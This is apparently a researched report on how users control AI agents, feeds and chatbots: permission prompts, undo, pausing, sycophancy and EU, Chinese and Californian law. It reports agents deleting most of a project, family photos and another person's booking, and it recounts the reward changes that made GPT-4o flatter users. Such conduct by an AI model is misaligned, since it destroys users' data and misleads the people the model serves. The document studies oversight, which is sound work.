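A user sets a limit once and doesn't have to think about it again until the agent runs into it. But users have to guess what the agent will need, and they may remove a limit that gets in the way. Zhong and colleagues describe someone who turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

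Limits also don't stop an agent from doing too much inside the area it is allowed to use. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described giving an agent access to a workspace, where it did more than they expected.

Many products give users little chance to set their own limits. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic AI reviewer that they could barely inspect or adjust. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser, the researchers found no way to set browser permissions.

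### Saying yes to almost everything

A permission prompt lets users approve or refuse a single action, but not change it. Neither "Allow" nor "Deny" lets them send a message without its attachment. They also have to answer again for the next action, so they are tempted to choose "always allow", which approves later actions by default.

As Claude Code's users gain experience, they let the agent run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. In its February report, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving each step. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't measure whether people interrupted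 in time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate isn't alarming in itself. Users do object when asked about the direction of the work, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

An experiment gives stronger evidence that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

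Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with the automatic check. The check became the default for Claude Code's main subscription plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so people may be more careful in real life. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands. As in the off-switch game, asking a person adds little protection if they rarely reject bad actions.

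Automatic review takes almost none of the user's attention, but it leaves most decisions to the provider's software. The review targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, so it may allow a harmless action that the user doesn't want.

Some products could use people's past approvals to predict what they will allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may keep approving because they are tired or facing a deadline, in which case the software would learn a preference they don't have.

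### Rules that say "ask me"

People who tire of prompts could decide some questions in advance. Yan tested this with 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

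One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
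| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules prompted them for a decision, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Rules also didn't reliably save time compared with approving everything, although they might over a longer period, because people only have to write them once.

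"Never" rules worked when people used them. In this experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, but only ten of the 35 people chose one. People couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, so "ask" probably seemed sensible.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport and confirm a flight, which counted as unrequested but might be welcome to many people. The day was also imaginary, so nobody lost money or privacy. People in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, even though some groups were better protected than others.

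Yan suggests the software could help people write narrower rules. If someone keeps approving messages to their sister, the software could offer to allow those automatically while still asking about messages to new people.

### Fewer questions and better previews

An agent can also save the user's attention by asking only about steps the user can't reverse. In February, Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions. About half of the actions were software engineering, so the share could be much higher for a personal assistant that sends messages and buys things.

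If an agent asks fewer questions, each one can include a preview of what the action will do. A preview might have helped the user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to tidy a desktop. According to Wang and colleagues, the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested previews with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction. In one example, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the user knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

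An ordinary prompt briefly described the action. The fullest preview quoted the original restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated what the file contained. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt and 24% with the fullest preview.

But people found the task more demanding with the preview, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. They also turned down more legitimate requests, 14% compared with 8%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the information itself, because a plain log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%. The difference between the log and the preview could be due to chance.

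Based on those times, answering an ordinary prompt for each of an agent's 1,000 actions would take about 4.5 hours. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions and there were eight of them, reading a full preview of each would take less than 4.5 minutes. Reading 50 previews would take about 28 minutes.

The saving depends on software recognising which steps are irreversible, and PocketOS's access key shows how easily a dangerous permission can go unnoticed. Even with the best preview, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a limit should block any action that must never happen.

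### Knowing when to look

Pausing lets a user change an agent's direction without abandoning the task. Anthropic found that 32% of user interruptions in Claude Code were to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 5% were to change the request.

A pause has to leave the agent's work in a sensible state. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and distinguished interrupting an agent from taking over its work. In both cases, the designer has to decide what happens to an action already in progress. If an agent has moved 40 of 100 photos when the user presses pause, it could stop there, finish the job or put the 40 back, and the user needs to know which it did.

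The harder problem for users is knowing when to pause. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), six of eight people said they were unsure when to check the agent, even though they could take over. They could watch the whole time, but then the agent would save them very little effort.

Zhou and colleagues had the agent stop at selected points and ask the user to check its work. They chose the points with a model that balances the time spent checking against the time spent redoing work. In an experiment with 48 people, participants finished tasks 13.5% faster this way than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred it.

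Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 6 of 30, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 25 steps. If the agent also pauses for a check after steps 10 and 20, the user can catch the mistake at step 10, and the agent redoes only five steps, saving 400 seconds. At 30 seconds each, the two extra checks add 60 seconds to every task, so they save time overall only if such a mistake happens in more than 15% of tasks.

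The agents available when Zhou and colleagues did their research made many mistakes. Today's agents make fewer, so users should need fewer checks to save time. But a check can still be worthwhile when a rare mistake would be very serious.

Agents can also decide when to stop and ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which lets users guide how the work is done as well as decide whether it continues. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

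### Undoing what the agent did

Undo lets users see the result before they judge it, but it is often missing when people need it. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people recovered from the damage, recovery was easy in 31% and difficult in 29%. In the other 40%, people permanently lost at least some data, or the agent did something irreversible, such as leaking a password.

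A file system built by researchers keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent also sees a list of what each command changed and can go back to an earlier version. Its tests covered 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documents.

Without the new system, Claude Code avoided the damage in one of the 11 tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the real files were still intact and a user could have rejected them.

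No real users took part in the test, so we don't know how many would have noticed the problem in those three tasks. Someone who approves 97% of prompts might accept a long list of changes just as quickly, but they would have to review the work only once, at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it.

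For everyday actions, Yan proposes that the agent act without approval after a short countdown, during which the user can cancel. The user could also undo the action afterwards. Yan hasn't tested this design. The countdown would help only users who are watching, so the chance to undo would matter more.

Undo works only if the provider plans for it before the agent starts. Copies of the files have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike PocketOS's backups. Some actions also affect people who aren't using the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to reverse this, it couldn't restore the member's place.

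## What must a user's correction do to count?

People can fail to correct an AI system even when they notice a mistake straight away and know exactly what they want. An agent may have no way to reverse what it did, and a feed may respond well to a button that most people have never seen. For a correction to work fully, seven things have to go right:

1. The user notices that the system isn't serving them.
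2. They find a control.
3. The control lets them express what is wrong.
4. The system changes in the way they asked.
5. They can see that it changed.
6. The change lasts as long as they want it to.
7. They can undo it, and they don't lose unrelated functions along the way.

A correction can improve a system even if the user never sees the change and can't undo it. But users may give up on a working control if they see no change, and may be afraid to try it if they can't undo its effect. In the Chinese interviews about "Not interested" buttons, many people worried that the effect would be permanent.

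A change can also last too long. Someone who asks a chatbot for a one-paragraph summary because they are in a hurry may not want short answers later. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI instructs the model not to store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. The model also mustn't claim that it has saved, deleted or forgotten something without confirmation that it has. A user who is falsely told "I'll remember that" may stop looking for a control that works.

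### An off switch and a "Not interested" button

The table applies the seven steps to the AI switch in Firefox and to YouTube's "Not interested" button.

| Step | "Block AI enhancements" in Firefox | "Not interested" on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Easy for buttons and pop-ups | Easy, because the unwanted video is on the screen |
| Find a control | The user has to open the AI controls page | About 56% of American adults who use YouTube know the button exists |
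| Express the complaint | "No AI", with exceptions for particular features | "Not this", which could mean the video, the channel or the subject |
| Get a change | The features disappear | The topic mostly leaves the homepage after many presses, but not the recommendations beside a playing video |
| See the change | Obvious | Hard to judge without counting videos |
| Keep the change | It survives updates and covers new AI features | Nobody has measured how long a large improvement lasts |
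| Undo it safely | The user can unblock everything or one feature | The rest of the feed stays, but users may forget what they rejected |

For users who want the AI gone, the switch works well once they find it. A user who just wants better link previews gets stuck at the third step, because even a switch that works perfectly can only remove the previews, not improve them.

YouTube's "Not interested" button suits someone who likes most of their feed but wants fewer horror films. It lets them express roughly the right complaint, but they have to repeat it many times and then work out whether YouTube acted on it.

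### How the losses multiply

The share of people who get through all seven steps is

s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆ × s₇

where each s is the share who pass that step among those who passed all the earlier ones. If 90% pass each step, only 48% pass all seven. At 80% a step, the total falls to 21%. A provider could therefore test each part of a control separately, get a good result every time, and still have a control that fails most people.

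The YouTube study by Liu, Wu and Resnick gives rough figures for three of the steps: 56% of users knew about the "Not interested" button, 83% of those who knew about it and had unwanted recommendations had tried it, and it removed 88% of unwanted homepage recommendations for automated accounts. Multiplying the three gives

0.56 × 0.83 × 0.88 ≈ 0.41

On these figures, the button would remove about 41% of the unwanted material overall, even though it removed almost 90% for the accounts that used it.

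Strictly speaking, we can't multiply these numbers, because the first two come from a survey of people and the third from software that pressed the button up to 40 times in a few hours. Someone who tried the button once in 2021 counts towards the 83%, but would have removed far less than 88%. If we replace the 88% with the 11% that Mozilla measured among volunteers in ordinary use, the result is about 5%.

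The calculation also assumes that people who use the button start with as many unwanted videos as everyone else. Suppose 46 of 100 people use it. If they start with 20 unwanted videos each and the others start with ten each, the button removes 55% of all unwanted videos. If the starting numbers are reversed, it removes only 26%.

The exercise is still useful for deciding what to fix. With the survey's figures, a button that removed everything would raise the total from 41% to 46%, while telling people about the existing button until 90% knew of it would raise the total to 66%. That gain would probably be smaller in practice, since people who learn about a button from a notice may use it less than people who went looking for one. But YouTube would probably still help more users by making the button easier to find than by improving the software behind it.

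### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers have asked a similar question about weapons that select their own targets. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* in a 2013 report on British weapons. Many governments liked the phrase but didn't agree on what it required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for meaningful human control. They begin by arguing that a person can take part in a decision without controlling it. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on affects what happens, but may have too little information or too few options to do anything else.

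Their conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to go, so the process behind their behaviour doesn't respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people and machines acting together.

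The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about the world. It covers what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. One example is software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

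A user's control can fail in the same way. The fake "Popularity" slider in the Twitter experiments pleased some people, but it shuffled the posts the same way whatever they asked for. A feed might also stop recommending cooking videos just after a user complains, but only because a craze for them has ended. To find out whether the complaint made the difference, someone has to know what the feed would have contained without it. Researchers did this on TikTok by cloning accounts, but an ordinary user has no cloned account to compare with.

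The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it might have, and to recognize that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this person to be able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just available to blame after one.

An ordinary user could probably be that person when the control is a simple off switch. The person must understand what the system can do but need not understand the mathematics inside it, and most people understand what it means for a feature to disappear. The condition is harder to meet with a feed, since YouTube users have to guess what pressing a button will do.

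The moral part is fairly easy with an AI agent. Anyone who has an agent write to their colleagues can see that the colleagues will hold them to what it writes. But users may have little idea what the agent could do with the access they have given it, as the PocketOS case showed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which nobody meets the condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Permission prompts can create the same problem. A provider may know that its agent makes mistakes and rely on users to catch them, while users click "Allow" because they assume the agent wouldn't propose anything dangerous. The provider can then trace the action only to someone who approved it without understanding it.

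The condition doesn't require that person to be the user, and a designer will often be better placed. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who operate a system have a duty to check that it lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers therefore have a duty not to make checking unduly difficult. A pilot, in their example, should check a plane's systems before takeoff but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what lies behind them. For an AI product, the designer's duty would include explaining what each control changes, in terms a user can check.

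A system can meet both conditions and still ignore its users' corrections, because it may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of the user's, and those reasons may be bad. Suppose engineers fully understand a feed, accept responsibility for it, and have tuned it to keep people watching however often they press "Not interested". Someone who thinks the viewer's reasons matter most in a personal feed would say this one fails. The company could disagree without contradicting the definition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant.

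Liu and Xu come closer to the seven steps. They hold that meaningful control combines understanding, intervention and responsibility that others can trace, and that human decisions must take effect. If a doctor disagrees with an AI's diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it and must then use the changed version. A system that overrides the doctor's revision would fail at the fourth step.

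### Changing your own copy or everyone's

Millions of ChatGPT users share the same few models. When a user sets warmth to "Less", only that user's chats should change. A thumbs-down can change the model for everyone, because OpenAI may use the rating in training.

A personal setting is easier to check and reverse than a rating. The user can compare replies before and after changing the setting, and change it back if they don't like the result. A rating is one of a huge number, so the user can't tell how it affected the next version of the model, or take it back after training is over.

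But a personal correction leaves the fault in place for everyone else. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, one user's correction in their own chat won't protect the next person who asks, so the provider should fix the error for everyone. If a user wants shorter answers, the provider shouldn't shorten everyone's. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argues for personal settings because, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

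### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed to this behaviour.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly with reinforcement learning, using *reward signals* to score their responses. Among other things, the signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

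The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably increased the flattery further, because they can favour agreeable answers.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. In this invented example, an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.95 on ratings.

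| Weight on ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Once ratings count for more than 40% of the total, training favours the flattering reply. This happens even if no user asks for flattery, as long as people press thumbs-up a bit more often when a reply pleases them.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before launch. Its automated tests looked good, though none of those it used to approve a launch measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

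The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version for everyone, which took about a day.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have become nearly as flattering without them. Still, the account shows how a correction can go wrong at the third step. A user might give a thumbs-up because an answer was accurate, kind, funny or what they had hoped to hear, and the button doesn't let them say which. In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

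The episode also involved both kinds of correction. Users who disliked the flattery could write a custom instruction against it, which would have affected only their own chats. OpenAI had to act to remove it for people who hadn't noticed it or who enjoyed the praise. Those people may have needed the correction most but were the least likely to make it themselves.

### Can people adjust a system in ways that harm them?

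A user who turns an AI feature off can lose something useful, but they can't make the feature flatter them or reinforce an obsession, as they could with graded controls. Someone with an eating disorder could ask a feed for more dieting videos, and someone with a delusion could tell a chatbot to stop disagreeing. Either request might pass all seven steps and still leave the person worse off.

One answer is for the provider to set outer limits and let users adjust the system within them, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core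 values* that the firm limits apply only where OpenAI thinks people need protection.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the Spec's rules differ in strength. *Root-level* rules come only from the Spec itself, and users can't override them. Users can explicitly override *user-level* principles. *Guidelines* are weaker still, because the model can depart from them when the context implies that the user would want it to. OpenAI also sets what it calls red lines, which rank above all of these. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the October 2026 version.

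The Spec neither fully permits nor forbids flattery. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask it to argue for one side, but Newsroom America reports that it shouldn't assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The rule covers the model's behavior in conversation, but the same reasoning applies to training on ratings, since a thumbs-up for a kind reply isn't a request for constant praise.

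The Spec favours a warning over a refusal for choices that people may regret. Mowshowitz quotes its example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that they may regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". If a user asked a chatbot never to disagree with them, a chatbot that applied this principle to its own settings might warn them that they could miss serious mistakes, and then let them choose.

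Outer limits work best against harm that is severe and easy to recognise, and help much less with harm that builds up slowly. Someone who makes a chatbot a little warmer every month may come to depend on it without ever reaching a limit.

A provider could reduce the risk by making its limits one-sided. A feed could let people remove every betting video but cap how many they can ask for. This wouldn't work for every quality, because it isn't always clear which direction is safer. A very cold chatbot could also be bad for someone in distress.

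Limits also block some of users' reasonable requests along with the harmful ones. A nurse who needs to know how much of a drug is fatal may run into a rule meant for someone else. The nurse can notice the problem, find the right place to complain and explain it clearly, and the system still won't change. If the system discloses that a fixed rule is responsible, the nurse can at least look elsewhere instead of repeatedly rewording the question.

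The provider also decides where the limits go, and can move them. In the October update, OpenAI changed its principle on controlling side effects from a root-level rule to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised users more control only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", and left itself to judge what was safe. A company could use the same wording to refuse a setting that would merely cost it money.

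OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so users can't assume that either the limits or the adjustable defaults work as written. Cornelißen suggests asking ChatGPT why it personalised a reply, because the Spec requires an honest and complete answer. That is a useful first check, but the model giving the answer may not be following the Spec. Comparing replies from two accounts that differ in only one setting would give better evidence.

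## What kind of control does the law require?

OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec whenever it likes, but a law can require providers to give users certain controls. Most laws on the subject require a way to turn something off, and few require a graded control.

The table compares four laws by what people can do under them and who gets to do it.

| Law | What people can do | Who has the control | When it applies |
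|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 (EU) | Switch to a feed that doesn't use a profile of them | Users of very large platforms | Since 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Overrule a result or stop the system | Staff of the organisation that uses the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (China) | Turn off personal recommendations, and delete the labels behind them | Users | Since March 2022 |
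| AB 566 (California) | Send one opt-out signal to every website | Anyone who uses a web browser | From January 2027 |

### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 38 applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The final text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these companies to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that doesn't rely on *profiling*, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests.

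The option to turn profiling off is all-or-nothing. A platform could comply by offering either a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows or a list of the most popular videos in the country, so someone who turns profiling off can't be sure of getting a feed they like better.

Article 27 also applies to smaller platforms, though not to the smallest companies. In the text adopted by the Council of the EU, a platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and "any options" users have to change them. If it offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able "to select and to modify at any time their preferred option". The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the platform where the feed appears.

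Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer a slider or a "Not interested" button, or set a standard for how well such controls must work. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* considers whether the two articles could move platforms from one default towards several controls. On their own, the articles guarantee only one alternative to the default.

A platform may also keep collecting data about users after they turn profiling off. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, has written guidelines that would restrict what data a platform can collect while the feed without profiling is on. The Board also advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling.

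### Must a chosen feed stay chosen?

Facebook and Instagram already had some feeds without profiling when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took their owner, Meta, to court. The group complained that people struggled to find these feeds and couldn't keep them. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, writes that the group and other European organisations first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, and that Bits of Freedom sued after talks with Meta failed. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025, in a fast procedure for urgent cases.

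The court examined the apps screen by screen, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. Instagram's home screen passed on iPhones, where users could switch directly, but failed on Android phones, where the switch was hidden. On Facebook, people had to go through a menu to another page to find posts in chronological order. Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos, had no version without profiling.

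Both apps also returned to the profiled feed when a user moved to another section or reopened the app. The court held that a "preferred option" has to stay in place until the user changes it. Opening another part of the app is not a decision to return to profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that making people choose "again and again" causes choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy. The court classed the resets as a dark pattern, which Article 25 of the DSA prohibits.

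Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day and takes five seconds to restore the setting each time would spend about five hours a year on it. Most people would give up long before then, and Meta would record them as using the profiled feed.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to add the switch to screens that lacked it. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta replied that it would need six to twelve months, and that any order should lapse after the Dutch election at the end of October. Fabbri points out that the two arguments together would have meant Meta never had to change anything.

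On 28 October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year. It accepted that the changes were complex and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. The election took place the next day, so the changes came too late for the voters whose access to information had made the case urgent.

Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment. Dutch users can now keep a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026). About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March while Meta dealt with technical problems.

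By then Meta had also appealed, but it dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest that in full proceedings instead. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of delay instead of 50. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

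The courts have not settled how the DSA applies across the EU, since these rulings are provisional and cover only users in the Netherlands. But the rulings show that an off switch can fail a legal test if the feature it turns off keeps coming back on.

Bits of Freedom also complained that people who turned profiling off lost important functions, much as Gmail users lose their inbox tabs if they turn off Google's AI. Neither court issued an order on this because the group hadn't asked for one.

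### Compliance and use

Other platforms face similar complaints. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, accused YouTube of making its option without profiling "counter-intuitive and difficult to access". This is not a ruling, but it concerns the same articles as the Dutch case.

Regulators also know little about how many people use these options. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, invited bids for research on how often people switch to a feed without profiling or otherwise adjust their recommendations. The duty had applied to those platforms for about two years by then.

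The Dutch case offers a good opportunity to find out. Between January and March, most Dutch users had a switch that kept its setting, while about 4% still had the old one. Meta could compare how many people in each group were using the feed without profiling after a month. If the 4% weren't chosen at random, that comparison would be less reliable, but Meta could also compare Dutch users with Belgian ones before and after the change.

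### A stop button for the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include software for hiring, education, policing and border control, and some products that contain AI, such as medical devices. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of the system. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Requiring a safe state addresses the objection that stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous, as it would be if a car switched off at 70 miles an hour.

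The organisation using the system appoints the overseer, who is often not the person the system affects. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications. A recruiter can overrule the software when it rejects someone, but the applicant can't, and may not know that software was involved. With 300 applications to get through, the recruiter has little reason to study the ones the software rejected, and may not look at them.

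EU data protection law gives people a right, in some cases, to ask for human review of a decision made entirely by software. This lets them complain after the decision, which is closer to what Hirschman called voice than to an off switch.

Inspectors can check whether a system has a stop button more easily than they can find out whether overseers would know when to press it. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains as too much trust in an AI's output. A realistic test would mix some wrong results in with the right ones and count how many the overseers caught. When Anthropic did this with permission prompts in Claude Code, most testers approved the dangerous command.

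Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it was due to apply to the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published nine days earlier postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will do little for most people who use AI at home. A general chatbot or a browser's link previews wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so providers will still decide whether their chatbots have a stop button.

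### Deleting the labels behind a feed

China's rules on recommendation algorithms require finer control than the DSA does. Under Article 17, providers must either let users receive recommendations that don't target their personal characteristics or give them a convenient way to turn recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the *tags* used to target them. A tag is a label the system attaches to a person, such as "new parent" or "horror fan".

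Someone who likes most of their feed could delete "horror fan" and keep "cooking". They would also see what the system had inferred about them, which a "Not interested" button doesn't show.

Modern feeds often represent a person's interests as long lists of unlabeled numbers, so deleting a readable tag may not remove the pattern behind it. Article 17 also doesn't specify how long a deletion has to last. If someone deletes "horror fan" and then watches one horror trailer, the system could put the tag back the same evening. The Amsterdam court had to settle a similar question about feeds.

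There don't seem to be any published figures on how many people in China delete their tags, or on what happens to their feeds when they do. Researchers could measure the effect on feeds by cloning accounts, as they did on TikTok. Probably few people delete tags, since most Kuaishou users don't flag a single video in a month, and flagging takes less effort than going through a list of tags.

### One choice for many websites

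California's AB 566, which became law in October 2025, is meant to save people from making the same choice over and over. From 1 January 2027, companies that make web browsers must include a setting that sends an *opt-out preference signal*. This is a message telling each website a person visits not to sell their personal information or share it for targeted advertising. The setting must be easy to find and use.

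California already required businesses to obey these signals. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of, among other things, ignoring them. But when AB 566 passed, Chrome and Safari had no built-in setting for sending the signals, so most people would have had to install an extension or change browsers.

One setting can replace the dozens of separate decisions that made cookie notices so burdensome in the American experiment. The signal is still limited, because it doesn't stop a website from profiling visitors with data it collects itself.

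AB 566 doesn't require browsers to turn the signal on by default, so inertia will limit how many people benefit. But requiring that could have backfired. Websites could choose whether to respect an earlier signal called Do Not Track. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, advertising groups said they would ignore it because users hadn't made the choice themselves. Turning a signal on by default protects more people only if the companies receiving it have to obey it.

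A similar signal could work for AI. Firefox's switch doesn't affect websites, but a browser could tell every search engine that its user doesn't want AI-written answers. AB 566 doesn't cover this, and search engines would have little reason to obey the signal unless a law required them to.

### Should sensitive AI features be off by default?

EU law already treats some uses of personal data more strictly than others. Platforms can profile people to choose what appears in their feeds, unless those people opt out. Since October 2025, advertisers have needed people's explicit consent to target them with political adverts online (*Big techs threat to European speech*, 2025). The DSA bans adverts based on profiling children or on sensitive data, such as health information (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

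Lawmakers could treat AI features the same way. A translation button could be on until the user removes it, while a feature that records the screen or reads private messages would stay off until the user agrees to it.

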